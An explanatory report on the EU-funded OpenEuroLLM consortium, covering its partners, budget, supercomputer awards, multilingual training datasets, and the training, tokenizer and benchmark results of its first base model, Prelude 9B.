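# OpenEuroLLM: the EU-funded consortium for open European foundation models

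## How the consortium was formed and what it promised (2022 to February 2025)

OpenEuroLLM is a three-year project, partly funded by the EU, in which about 20 European universities, companies and supercomputing centres are building openly documented language models for all the official EU languages and several others. It released its first official model, Prelude 9B, in early December 2026, and its final models are due on 31 January 2028.

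A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Prelude has about nine billion parameters, hence the "9B". A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that other people can adapt to their own purposes, such as taking notes in a hospital or running a town council's help desk.

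Training usually has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text (about ten trillion tokens for Prelude). The result is a base model, which has learned a lot but makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with four more questions, because a lot of internet text follows that pattern. The second stage, post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Prelude is still a base model. In its release announcement, *Prelude 9B*, OpenEuroLLM warned that the model has "no refusal behaviour or conversational ability" and promised a post-trained version within a few weeks.

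OpenEuroLLM promised from the beginning that its models would be fully open. The developer of a fully open model publishes the training data, code and training records along with the parameters, so that outsiders can check what the model was trained on and, with enough computers, repeat the work. If a model is only open-weight, anyone can download its parameters, but the developer may keep everything else private, including the training data.

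### From HPLT to OpenEuroLLM

Jan Hajič, a computational linguist at Charles University in Prague, coordinates OpenEuroLLM. He also coordinated the project it grew out of, High Performance Language Technologies (HPLT), which began in 2022 with a budget of €6 million. HPLT's organisers originally proposed to deliver language models, as Meyer reported in *AI’s English focus puts many countries at a disadvantage* (2025). After OpenAI released ChatGPT, they decided instead to produce a high-quality dataset on which others could train multilingual models.

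This made sense because six million euros was too little to build a competitor to ChatGPT, and clean text in languages like Finnish or Albanian was scarce for everybody. Yasser Jadidi, chief research officer at the German AI company Aleph Alpha, told Meyer that most accessible text on the internet is in English, which puts other languages at a disadvantage. Most of OpenEuroLLM's participants came from HPLT, so when money for models appeared, they had already worked together and had a dataset to start from.

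The money came through the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology across the EU. The European Commission opened the round of calls in February 2024, which led to three projects. OpenEuroLLM was to build the models. LLMs4EU, a project of similar standing, was to adapt them for use in fields from commerce to public administration and education. ALT-EDIC4EU was to coordinate. *OpenEuroLLM* (Hajič, 2025), a set of seminar slides from March 2025, put the total for the three projects at about €80 million, excluding supercomputer time.

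OpenEuroLLM is meant to train a base model on all the European languages, and LLMs4EU is meant to fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples from a particular field. The two projects overlap somewhat, since OpenEuroLLM's plans from March 2025 already included data for instruction-tuning and reasoning, and the consortium itself is now post-training Prelude. This overlap is probably unavoidable, because a base model is hard to judge, and harder to interest anybody in, until it has been trained to follow instructions. LLMs4EU's part is better understood as the work that comes after a general-purpose assistant exists.

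The Alliance for Language Technologies (ALT-EDIC), a body through which EU member states pool their work on language technology, links the projects and is one of OpenEuroLLM's partners. Czechia joined it in May 2024. According to vyzkumne-infrastruktury.cz's *The Ministry of Education will co-fund the building of a large AI* (2025), that cooperation led to Czech participation in several Digital Europe projects, including OpenEuroLLM.

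Work started on 1 February 2025. By then OpenEuroLLM also had a seal from the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP), an EU scheme that labels good proposals in technologies the Union considers strategic. OpenEuroLLM was the first project with Digital Europe funding to get one, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. In his slides Hajič listed the seal under "computing facilities", directly below the large allocations of supercomputer time he hoped for later, which suggests he expected it to help the project get computing time.

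### The partners

Charles University published a list of 20 partners at the launch. EuroHPC, in the last row, is the EU's joint undertaking that funds and shares Europe's public supercomputers.

| Type | Partners |
|---|---|
| Universities and research organisations | Charles University (Czechia, coordinator); ALT-EDIC (France); Eindhoven University of Technology (Netherlands); ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Fraunhofer IAIS, Research Center Jülich, University of Tübingen (Germany); AI Sweden, through Lindholmen Science Park (Sweden); University of Helsinki, University of Turku (Finland); University of Oslo (Norway) |
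| Companies | AMD Silo AI (Finland, co-lead); Prompsit Language Engineering (Spain); LightOn (France); Aleph Alpha Research and ellamind (both Germany) |
| EuroHPC centres | CSC (Finland); Cineca (Italy); SURF (Netherlands); Barcelona Supercomputing Center (Spain) |

The EU's own list, in Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*, has only 19 names and leaves out the University of Helsinki. The most likely explanation is that Helsinki takes part without receiving the grant directly, since the EU's list covers beneficiaries, though neither list includes a reason. Helsinki's logo is still on the project's website, so 20 is the better figure for the consortium and 19 for the EU's listed beneficiaries. The partner logos in OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* also include ELDA, a French agency that distributes language resources and appears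 on neither list.

The number of computing centres also varies by source. Charles University quoted Hajič as saying at the launch event that the partners included five of Europe's big centres, but the table lists four. The fifth is presumably Jülich, which the official list classes as a research organisation although it runs a supercomputer.

Charles University takes part through its Institute of Formal and Applied Linguistics, which has a staff of about 100, including some 30 doctoral students. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen works on methods for initial training and post-training. Aleph Alpha's main task is evaluation, for which it is to supply tests that, unlike most such tests, are not simply machine translations of English ones. A test translated into Finnish measures whether a model knows what an American test-writer thought worth asking, and its language isn't quite what Finns write.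 The supercomputing centres bring staff who know their own machines, so that the researchers don't lose months learning how to run a large job on each of them.

An Open Strategic Partnership Board advises the project. Its members include open-source developers, legal experts and specialists from outside the EU. The open research communities LAION, open-sci and OpenML cooperate with the project but are not partners.

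At the launch, Hajič led the project together with Peter Sarlin, co-founder of Silo AI. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), published that March, lists AMD Silo AI as the co-lead and names no person. Tech.eu's *Peter Sarlin’s PostScriptum acquires majority stake in Brillian to accelerate global growth* (2026) covers a November purchase by Sarlin's own firm. Neither source establishes that he has left OpenEuroLLM, but the safest description of the leadership today is Hajič and the company AMD Silo AI. The American chipmaker AMD has owned that company throughout the project, having bought it in 2024 for $665 million.

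In September 2026, Aleph Alpha agreed to merge with the Canadian developer Cohere (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, SiliconANGLE). In their joint announcement (Cohere, 2026), the two companies described the merged company as Canadian-German and promised governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty. Aleph Alpha's place in the consortium seems not to have changed so far. When Prelude came out, the Czech journalist Sedlák still counted it among the project's companies in *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*.

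### The money

The budget is €37.4 million over three years, of which the EU pays €20.65 million, or about 55 per cent. Hajič's slides give the rule behind the split only as "25/50% co-funding". That makes sense if it refers to what the partners must find: a quarter of their costs for some of them and half for the others. (It can't be the EU's share, since the EU would then never pay more than half.)

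The remaining €16.75 million comes from several sources. The Czech education ministry covers the national share for Charles University, and Hajič's slides of June 2025, again titled *OpenEuroLLM*, also list other partners' national agencies as funders. Companies such as Aleph Alpha and Silo AI contribute their researchers' time. A good part of the €37.4 million budget is therefore salaries that were already being paid, so the consortium doesn't have the full amount in cash to spend.

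Spread evenly, the total comes to about €620,000 per partner per year. The EU's contribution alone is about €360,000 a year for each of its 19 beneficiaries. The real shares surely differ a good deal, but these amounts are roughly enough to fund a small research group at each institution. EuroHPC separately grants the supercomputer time for large-scale training, so none of this money pays for it.

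Sarlin gave a budget of €52 million in TNW's *European AI alliance unveils LLM alternative to Silicon Valley and DeepSeek* (2025), but the article has no breakdown that would explain the difference from €37.4 million. The €80 million in Hajič's slides covers the whole family of projects. Sedlák put OpenEuroLLM's budget at about 860 million Czech crowns, mostly from grants, which is much closer to €37.4 million than to €52 million. ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a partner in the consortium, also uses the €37.4 million figure.

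### Aims, dates and languages

The consortium aims to make its models open, compliant and diverse. Openness covers the data, the documentation, the training and testing code, and the measures of quality. Compliance means following EU regulation, including the AI Act and the rules on personal data and copyright. Diversity refers to languages. At the launch, Hajič argued that making everything public, from the training data to the finished model, would let the project prove that it had followed the rules. The project planned to delete people's names from the training text automatically, but he admitted to Meyer that this might not always work.

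Accounts of how good the models were supposed to be differed. Hajič hoped they would be competitive "not only with today's models" but with whatever would be available three years later, at the end of the project. Sarlin described a more modest goal, which was to give European companies models in their own languages that they could adapt, own and control. "This isn't about creating a general purpose chatbot," he told TNW. Edouard Geoffrois, the director of ALT-EDIC, had in mind small businesses that can't afford the big commercial models or would rather run a model on their own premises than rent it as a service.

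A project could fail Hajič's test while passing the other two. A bank that wants a Slovene assistant on its own servers needs a model that is good enough in Slovene, even if it isn't the best in the world. The bank also needs some reason to prefer that model to the open-weight models that American and Chinese companies give away.

OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables* sets out the formal commitments:

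- 31 July 2025: a first catalogue of training datasets for each language, and a plan for publicity.
- 31 July 2026: the first models, the texts used to train them, and a package of evaluation code.
- 31 July 2027: the final dataset.
- 31 January 2028: the final models, with reports on their training and evaluation.

In February 2025, people in the project told Meyer that an intermediate model might be possible within a year. The formal date was about six months after that, and the first official model came later still. The end of the schedule also looks tight, with only six months between the final dataset and the final models, so either the last training run is short or it begins before the dataset is officially finished.

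The number of languages varies from one document to the next. At the launch, the project gave the number as "32+". Hajič explained that the 32 were the 24 official languages of the EU and eight languages of countries in talks to join, and that the plus stood for big languages that matter to Europe's trade with the rest of the world. His slides from the same month mention data for "37+" languages, presumably including some of those trade languages. For Prelude, the release announcement lists 35 languages in the training data. The model's own page, *Prelude 9B*, by OpenEuroLLM, lists 36 target languages and adds that they cover the EU's co-official languages, which have official status in part of a country, like Catalan in Spain. Hajič's breakdown of the 32 did not include such languages. It is unclear why the two pages about Prelude differ by one, but perhaps one of them leaves out English.

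The consortium promised to cover 32 languages, and its first model, Prelude, was trained on 35 or 36. About 80 per cent of Prelude's training mix is English, mathematics and code, and all the other languages share the remaining fifth.

### Objections at the launch

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people building language models in Europe. Anastasia Stasenko, co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, doubted that a consortium of about twenty organisations could be as focused as a small company. When Meyer raised the same concern, Jadidi answered that open-source projects often have a wide range of contributors and don't suffer for it.

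The comparison is imperfect because in a typical open-source project a few maintainers decide what goes in, and anyone who disagrees can leave. In an EU project, every partner has a budget and a set of tasks that it agreed to before the work began. Hajič sounded less sure after a year. In OpenEuroLLM's progress report of March 2026, he called building a model within a large consortium "a challenging task" and credited "especially the core partners" with meeting the first year's goals. That reads like a partial concession to Stasenko that the project works to the extent that a smaller group inside it does the work.

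Sarlin defended the project differently, telling TNW that it was unusual because it brought many of Europe's leading AI organisations into one focused effort instead of many small, fragmented ones. This argument is less convincing because another EU-backed project with almost the same name already existed.

EuroLLM is developed by a group that includes the Lisbon translation company Unbabel, Lisbon's Instituto Superior Técnico and the University of Edinburgh. In *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe*, a talk given in March 2025, Martins (2025) said the project aimed to develop the best open European language models, trained from scratch. It covered the 24 official EU languages and 11 others. By then the group had finished two models, with 1.7 billion and nine billion parameters, using a EuroHPC grant on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona. OpenEuroLLM's own nine-billion-parameter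 model was still 21 months away.

André Martins, who leads research at Unbabel, complained about the overlap on LinkedIn when OpenEuroLLM was announced. He hoped the different groups would share what they knew instead of starting over with each new grant. Hajič told TechCrunch in February 2025 that the situation was unfortunate and that he would like to cooperate, but that his EU funding limited what he could do with partners outside the EU, including British universities.

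The critics got at least some of what they wanted on this point. Hajič's slides from March 2025 list LAION and open-sci as the informal cooperations on the model side. By June, he had put EuroLLM at the head of that list, and OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM later built a training dataset together. They remain separate projects with separate models, however, and a company looking for a European model now has to tell them apart.

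The consortium described itself as bringing together "Europe's leading AI companies", but it did not include Mistral, the Paris company that is Europe's best-known developer of language models. Hajič told TechCrunch that he had approached Mistral but that this had not led to a focused discussion. One possible reason is that Mistral sells access to its models, so it had little to gain from a project that commits its members to publishing their training data. A few hundred thousand euros a year would probably not have changed that.

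Meyer also criticised the size of the budget, calling it "a pittance" beside the $100 billion first tranche of Stargate, the American programme to build data centres for AI. That tranche was roughly 2,600 times as large. The comparison is a little unfair, since Stargate was paying for buildings and chips, while OpenEuroLLM was mostly paying researchers to use existing supercomputers. Sarlin made much the same point in reply, and said the project also had a commitment of computing time that might be worth more than the whole budget.

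If so, nearly everything depended on how much computing time the consortium would get, rather than on its budget. In March 2025 it had some hours left over from earlier projects, and Hajič said it would apply for the rest.

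## Gathering computing time and training data (February 2025 to mid-2026)

Training a large model takes many graphics processors (GPUs) running together for weeks. EuroHPC allocates GPU time through calls for proposals, and even a project with an EU grant and computing centres among its partners, like OpenEuroLLM, has to apply. In slides from June 2025, Hajič expected the project's GPU time to come from EuroHPC's 2025 calls and later from "strategic allocations".

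EuroHPC usually grants this time in GPU hours, each of which is an hour of work by one graphics processor. Sixty-four processors running for two days use about 3,000 GPU hours, which is enough to train a small experimental model. A million GPU hours would keep a thousand processors running for six weeks.

### The awards

The first award came in May 2025, when OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced 1.5 million GPU hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, for one year. The consortium planned to use the hours on small models to work out how to filter and mix its text and which architecture to use before committing to large ones.

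A day later it announced 3 million GPU hours on Leonardo, in Italy, for MultiSynt, a six-month joint project with EuroLLM. The hours were mostly for making synthetic training data, which is text that a model has written or translated. Ellamind came up with the idea and Prompsit led the work, according to OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* (2025). André Martins of EuroLLM, who had complained in February about groups starting over with each new grant, said in Unbabel's *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power* (2025) that the project was about "ensuring Europe owns its language data".

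In December, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced its largest award, over 10 million GPU hours across LUMI, Leonardo, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. OpenEuroLLM was the first AI project to receive strategic access at several EuroHPC centres. Magnus Sahlgren, a head of research at AI Sweden, called the award "the fuel we need" (AI Sweden, *OpenEuroLLM secures strategic access to multiple supercomputers*, 2025).

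MultiSynt also got a separate award on MareNostrum 5 that month. EuroHPC JU's *MultiSynt* lists it as 500,000 node hours over 12 months. A node is a computer with several GPUs. If each node has four, as on LUMI, the award equals 2 million GPU hours.

Sarlin had suggested at the launch that the computing time might be worth more than the whole budget. The hours have no obvious price, but ten million GPU hours would match the €37.4 million budget at €3.74 an hour, and the EU's €20.65 million contribution at about €2.07. The two awards from May bring the total to 14.5 million hours, which would match the whole budget at €2.58 an hour. These are rough averages, since an hour on LUMI's AMD chips doesn't provide the same amount of training as an hour on Leonardo's Nvidia chips.

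Even so, Hajič said in OpenEuroLLM's progress report of March 2026 that "securing more compute for creating the final models" remained a significant challenge. MultiSynt's planning figures help to explain why. In OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt*, the team estimated that training a model with 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens would take 100,000 hours on Leonardo's A100 chips. The work grows roughly in proportion to both parameters and tokens. Ten trillion tokens would therefore take about a million hours, and a model with 80 billion parameters, trained on the same ten trillion, would take ten million. That is about the size of the entire strategic award, with almost nothing left for experiments or failed runs. (Newer chips would need fewer hours.)

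EuroLLM has its own grant of 2 million GPU hours on Jupiter from 2026, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*.

### Too little text

In July 2025, Oepen, Bañón and colleagues (2025) counted the text available in the project's 36 target languages in *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets*. For each language, they used the highest count from three large multilingual web datasets, because the datasets overlap too much for their counts to be added together.

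| Tokens available | Languages |
|---|---|
| Over 1 trillion | English |
| 100 billion to 1 trillion | Dutch, French, German, Greek, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish |
| 10 to 100 billion | Bosnian, Bulgarian, Catalan, Croatian, Czech, Danish, Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Norwegian, Romanian, Slovak, Slovene, Swedish, Turkish, Ukrainian |
| 1 to 10 billion | Albanian, Basque, Galician, Georgian, Icelandic, Macedonian, Serbian |
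| Under 1 billion | Irish, Maltese |

English had about 17 trillion tokens, more than 20,000 times as many as Irish, which had about 800 million. The consortium trains even its small experimental models on 100 billion tokens, so a model trained only on Irish would have to go through all the available text about 125 times.

The count was part of a shared catalogue of training data, which the consortium keeps on LUMI and copies to other EuroHPC machines. Before the catalogue existed, each language-model project on these machines had to download and store its own copy of the same few datasets. The first version held five datasets, about 110 terabytes compressed, and anyone with access to LUMI can read them. A dataset qualifies if it is generally accessible, has clear terms of use and doesn't explicitly restrict modification or training. These criteria are fairly loose, and inclusion doesn't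 mean the consortium has judged the text legally safe to train on.

One remedy for the shortage is to search more of the web. HPLT, the project OpenEuroLLM grew out of, did this for *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), starting with 7.2 petabytes of archived web pages and ending with 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. The team extracted the text from each page, identified its language, removed near-duplicates and scored what was left for quality. The previous version had removed duplicates only within each crawl. For most languages the new one removed them across all crawls, and the average share of unique passages rose from 52 to 73 per cent.

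Fluent speakers then read samples in 23 languages. Pornography made up less than 2 per cent of the sample in most languages, but about 70 per cent of the "Bosnian" documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. Judging quality by eye was hard, and one Czech reader marked 34 per cent of the texts as unnatural while another marked 1 per cent.

A more objective test is to train models on the text. Oepen and colleagues trained a 2.15-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens for each combination of language and dataset, and compared the results in seven languages. Models trained on HPLT 3.0 did better than those trained on its predecessor or on FineWeb, a popular dataset from the company Hugging Face, but worse than those trained on MADLAD-400, an older Google dataset with about a fifth as much non-English text. This suggests that careful selection can matter more than size, and the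 HPLT team called for follow-up studies of the result.

Searching harder turned up little extra text for the smallest languages. HPLT 3.0 contains only about a billion tokens each of Maltese and Irish, and there may not be much more to find.

### Translating English into 36 languages

MultiSynt responded by translating good English text. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (*MultiSynt/MT*, 2026) started with the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, a collection of web pages that Nvidia had filtered. They randomly sampled 155 million documents, about 100 billion tokens, and gave the same documents to every translation system.

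To choose the systems, they had one native speaker of each of seven languages rate translations of ten documents without knowing which system had produced them. Tower+, a family of models specialised in translation, came first in every language. They dropped the general-purpose language models, which did much worse. OPUS-MT, a collection of far smaller translation models, did no better on average than the general-purpose models, but it took little computing power to run and covered languages that Tower+ did not.

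The team therefore used both. A Tower+ model with 9 billion parameters translated the documents into 16 languages, and one with 72 billion translated them into five. OPUS-MT covered all 36 languages, with similar HPLT models used for five of them. The OPUS-MT and HPLT models are small and work on short passages, so the team had to split each document and reassemble it after translation.

The translations came to about 4.8 trillion tokens, or 7.1 trillion counting each system's version separately. Maltese went from one billion tokens to 178 billion. For Spanish and German, HPLT 3.0 still has five or six times as much natural text. The 4.8 trillion tokens are the same 155 million documents in 36 languages, so a model trained on all of them would see many ways of saying things, but no more facts than the original 100 billion English tokens contain.

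Tower+ used about 3.1 million GPU hours on Leonardo, slightly more than the whole award, although the plan had been to use half of the award for large-scale production. Based on the running times that Idahl and colleagues report, the small models used only about 170,000 to 220,000 GPU hours on LUMI, for more than twice as many tokens.

#### How it compared with native text

To test the corpus, the team trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using the same architecture and training settings. Some models learned from translated text and others from HPLT 2.0, which consists mostly of text originally written in the language being tested. The main comparison averaged scores on standard tests in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish.

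The models trained on OPUS-MT's translations needed only 28 billion of the 100 billion training tokens to match the final score of the native-text models. After all 100 billion, they scored about 15 per cent higher.

This large gain may have nothing to do with translation. The English source was filtered more strictly for quality than HPLT 2.0, and Idahl and colleagues accept that this could explain the whole gain. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, since filtering native text as strictly would leave very little in a small language. However, none of the five languages is among those with the least text. The corpus would matter most for a language like Maltese, but nobody has yet shown that training on 178 billion tokens of machine-translated Maltese produces a good model.

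The tests also favour models trained on translated text, because many are translated from English and these models reflect an English view of the world. The results were different in Norwegian, which has a large set of tests made by people in Norway. Models trained on native text were better at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster, and they had a higher average score across all 33 Norwegian tests. Models trained on translated text did better on Norwegian adaptations of two American tests of common sense and science.

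Multiple-choice tests also miss fluency. Swedish was the only language in which the team trained a model on each of the three systems' translations, and those models scored nearly the same. Another language model then judged sentences that the trained models had written freely in five languages. It rated the models trained on Tower+ translations above those trained on OPUS-MT's, which matched the human ratings of the translations. It also rated models trained on translated text as at least as fluent as those trained on native text.

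Human readers, however, more often preferred the native-text models in five of the six languages with enough votes, including Swedish and Finnish. This is weak evidence because there were only 482 votes, half of them on Swedish text, but a Finnish reader is arguably a better judge of Finnish than a language model is. The team recommends using translated text alongside native text rather than instead of it, which seems right.

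### Text with fewer copyright problems

OpenEuroLLM developed the MixtureVitae dataset with LAION, open-sci and the company Ontocord to address a different shortage, of text that developers can use with little legal risk. The dataset contains 211 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text, government documents, and synthetic text from models with permissive licences (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025).

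They trained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on it and on rival datasets. After 300 billion tokens, including some repeated text, the largest model solved 53 per cent of the problems in a test of school mathematics. Models of the same size trained on the same amount of other text solved between 2 and 6 per cent. The difference came mainly from the mathematics, reasoning and instruction examples, not the licences. Removing those examples in a shorter run cut the score from 47 to 3 per cent.

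OpenEuroLLM was too generous in calling MixtureVitae the first permissive dataset to match or outperform strong non-permissive ones such as FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), including several of MixtureVitae's developers, trained models of four sizes on nine English datasets with a single recipe, so that others could measure new datasets against them. At the largest size, MixtureVitae's average over 11 tests came close to FineWeb-Edu's, but almost entirely because of two tests that reward practice with instructions. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu averaged 0.64 and MixtureVitae 0.59.

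Nemotron-CC's high-quality part, the source of MultiSynt's translations, did best overall. MixtureVitae ranked near the bottom for models with 0.13 billion parameters but in the middle at 1.7 billion, so a team that had tested only the smallest models would have rejected it. This is a problem for any project that uses small models to plan large ones, as OpenEuroLLM does.

### What the trial models decided

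The consortium's own trials began with single-language models. In July 2025, OpenEuroLLM and HPLT released 38 models with 2.15 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of HPLT 2.0 in one language. Each model took about 3,000 GPU hours on LUMI, according to OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025), so the full set took about 114,000. Researchers can use the models as a baseline for comparing languages, datasets and tests.

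They are less useful for the languages that most need help. When the HPLT team compared datasets with models of this size, it had to drop Basque and Galician because scores on tests in those languages did not improve reliably during training.

The consortium trained a second group of models, also with about 2 billion parameters, on different mixes of languages. More English tends to help with general knowledge, but it leaves less room for other data. Each model's training used 4 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as before. One of the models, *datamix-2b-en*, took about 165,000 GPU hours, according to a mirrored copy of its model card.

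The consortium then moved up to models with 9 billion parameters. OpenEuroLLM's public list of models includes two of that size, labelled "80-20" and "60-40", presumably for the ratio of English, mathematics and code to other languages. According to a mirrored copy of OpenEuroLLM's *datamix-9b-80-20*, that model took about 700,000 GPU hours on LUMI. If the other took the same, the pair used nearly as many hours as the entire LUMI award of May 2025.

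In March 2026, OpenEuroLLM wrote that the 2-billion-parameter trials would inform decisions about larger models, but it did not name a winning mix. The choice of about 80 per cent English, mathematics and code for Prelude suggests that the 80-20 mix won. That choice also makes the shortage of text less pressing. Out of ten trillion tokens, two trillion would be left for the 35 other target languages, or about 57 billion each if divided equally. MultiSynt alone has more than 100 billion tokens for nearly every one of them, so the consortium has to decide which text to leave out when training a model of this kind.

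## Prelude 9B, the first model (mid-2026 to December 2026)

In March 2026, OpenEuroLLM planned to release an 8-billion-parameter model by the summer and a larger one afterwards. By 22 July it had put unfinished versions of Prelude online as "research artifacts", but it left the main download branch empty for the final model. The final model came out in early December. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) dates the announcement to 2 December, but Faisal's *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* (2026) and Cornelißen's *Prelude 9B: Europas offenes Basismodell ist da* (KIberblick, 2026) both give 3 December, which is better supported.

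The first models were due on 31 July, so the finished one was four months late. OpenEuroLLM had committed to an "initial release" of tokenizers and model weights (the parameters), and the July versions included both, which may have been enough to meet the contract. But those versions were not much use to a company waiting for a model to build on, because training was far from finished. The training texts were due on the same day, and some were still missing in December.

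In its announcement, OpenEuroLLM gave no reason for the delay, and computing time alone doesn't seem to explain it. At the rate MultiSynt used for planning, Prelude needed about 1.1 million GPU hours on Leonardo, or six and a half weeks on 1,024 GPUs. In July, OpenEuroLLM's example for users was a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) that had already been trained on 1.05 trillion tokens. An uninterrupted run would have finished from there by about the beginning of September. Perhaps the run was slower than planned or had to wait for the machine, and the team still had to extend and test the model afterwards.

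### The training run

Prelude closely follows the design of Qwen 3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenEuroLLM copied the architecture but trained its own parameters from scratch. Text passes through 36 layers, and between them the model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Prelude is a dense model, meaning every token goes through all of each layer, whereas some larger models use only part of a layer for each token. Borrowing a proven design was sensible for a first model because it removed one source of failure and lets Prelude run on software that people already use for other models.

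The consortium used 256 of Leonardo's nodes, with four GPUs each. Sedlák identifies the chips as Nvidia A100s, a type that first came out in 2020. At each step, the GPUs processed 2,048 passages of 4,096 tokens and then adjusted the parameters once. The total follows from the number of steps:

2,048 × 4,096 = 8,388,608 tokens per step

1,192,093 steps × 8,388,608 tokens ≈ 10 trillion tokens

The learning rate controls how far each step moves the parameters. OpenEuroLLM raised it over the first 4,000 steps to a peak of 0.00035, held it there for about 950,000 steps, and then lowered it steadily over the last 238,476. This last phase, called annealing, made up a fifth of the run, or about 2 trillion tokens. A high learning rate speeds up progress, but the parameters keep overshooting good values and settle only when the rate comes down. Developers often save their best text for annealing because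 this phase has a large effect on the finished model.

Because the learning rate was held constant for so long, the team can also go back to a checkpoint from before the annealing and continue from there, with more data or a different ending, instead of starting again. It saved a checkpoint every 2,400 steps, or about every 20 billion tokens.

A passage of 4,096 tokens is short, roughly 3,000 words of English. OpenEuroLLM later extended the context, the amount of text the model can take in at once, to 262,144 tokens, 64 times as many. Qwen's design marks a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers inside the model by an angle that grows with the position. Far beyond the lengths used in training, this produces combinations of angles that did not occur in training. Slowing the rotation keeps more of them within the range used in training. In a long-context test version from the summer,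 OpenEuroLLM slowed the rotation by raising the setting that controls it from 100,000 to 64 million.

### A quarter of the model for its vocabulary

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces. OpenEuroLLM trained one tokenizer with 262,144 entries for European languages, and another with half as many. In its test on 200 Wikipedia articles in each of 38 languages, the larger tokenizer needed an average of 2.12 tokens per word and the smaller one 2.31, according to a mirrored copy of an OpenEuroLLM tokenizer page. The larger vocabulary therefore represents the same text with about 8 per cent fewer tokens, so the text takes less computation to process and more of it fits in the context.

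The model pays for this in parameters. Each vocabulary entry needs 4,096 of them for reading and another 4,096 for writing:

| Part of Prelude | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary, for reading | 1.074 billion |
| Vocabulary, for writing | 1.074 billion |
| The 36 layers | 6.946 billion |
| Total | 9.095 billion |

The vocabulary takes up 2.15 billion parameters, nearly a quarter of the model. The smaller vocabulary would have needed about half as many. The larger vocabulary may be why the 8B model planned in March became a 9B model, since the same layers with Qwen 3 8B's vocabulary would total about 8.2 billion parameters.

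EuroLLM chose a smaller vocabulary. According to the technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the vocabulary of EuroLLM 9B takes up about 1.05 billion of its 9.15 billion parameters, which leaves 8.1 billion for everything else. In OpenEuroLLM's test, EuroLLM's tokenizer needed 2.27 tokens per word, only 7 per cent more than Prelude's. Prelude's larger vocabulary therefore seems hard to justify in a model of this size. It makes more sense as preparation for larger models, in which the same vocabulary takes up a much smaller share of the parameters.

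The average also hides a poor result for Georgian, one of the project's 36 target languages. OpenEuroLLM typed in the language list for its first tokenizer by hand and accidentally left Georgian out. Without any Georgian word pieces, the tokenizer splits Georgian text into single bytes. Each Georgian letter takes three bytes, so a word averages almost 23 tokens. OpenEuroLLM has since trained a second version, which averages 2.83 tokens per Georgian word.

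Prelude almost certainly uses the first version of the tokenizer, because its vocabulary size includes an extra padding token that the second version moved. If so, its full context holds more than 200,000 words of English but only about 11,000 of Georgian. The new tokenizer lowered the average over the 36 languages from 2.43 to 1.79 tokens per word, but most of that improvement is in Georgian. Without Georgian, the average fell from about 1.85 to 1.76, and Czech, German, Italian and Polish need slightly more tokens per word than before.

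### The data mix

English, mathematics and code make up 80 per cent of the mix. The English comes mainly from DCLM and Nemotron-CC, both filtered collections of web pages, and the code from the StarCoder dataset. For the other languages, OpenEuroLLM used HPLT 3.0, MultiSynt's machine translations and FinePDFs, a collection of text from PDF files. Its list of sources doesn't include MixtureVitae, the dataset the consortium helped develop to reduce legal risk.

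If the other languages shared their fifth equally, each would get about 57 billion tokens but not the same amount of text, because the tokenizer needs more tokens per word in some languages than in others. Estimated from the tokenizer's results on a set of translated sentences, 57 billion tokens would be about 39 billion words of German, 24 billion of Maltese or 2.5 billion of Georgian.

This is a small part of the text that exists in a large language such as German, but far more than anyone has found on the web in a small one such as Maltese, so most of the Maltese text would have to be translated or repeated. Prelude's developers warn that the model performs best in languages with plenty of data.

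### Test results

The consortium ran the published tests itself. Its multilingual set includes reading comprehension (Belebele), academic questions (Global MMLU), questions from local exams (INCLUDE), grammar (MultiBLiMP) and common sense (xHellaSwag). It ranks Prelude "consistently among the strongest of the open models evaluated" on these tests, but calls the English results "broadly competitive" with fully open models of similar size.

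The fullest comparison covers German. Cornelißen, who went through the consortium's charts, found that Prelude had a higher average than all the other fully open models, including Switzerland's Apertus 8B, Olmo 3 7B from the American institute Ai2, and EuroLLM 1.5 9B. It also beat Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B had a noticeably higher average than Prelude, although Prelude matched or beat it on a few tests, such as one on answering questions in a conversation. In the multilingual comparison, the two had about the same average.

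Matching Qwen3.5 9B would be a very good result for a first model, but test questions in the training data could have inflated some scores. OpenEuroLLM removed such questions from the English tests it used, but acknowledged that it had not explicitly checked the German ones. It also doesn't mention a check in its description of the multilingual tests.

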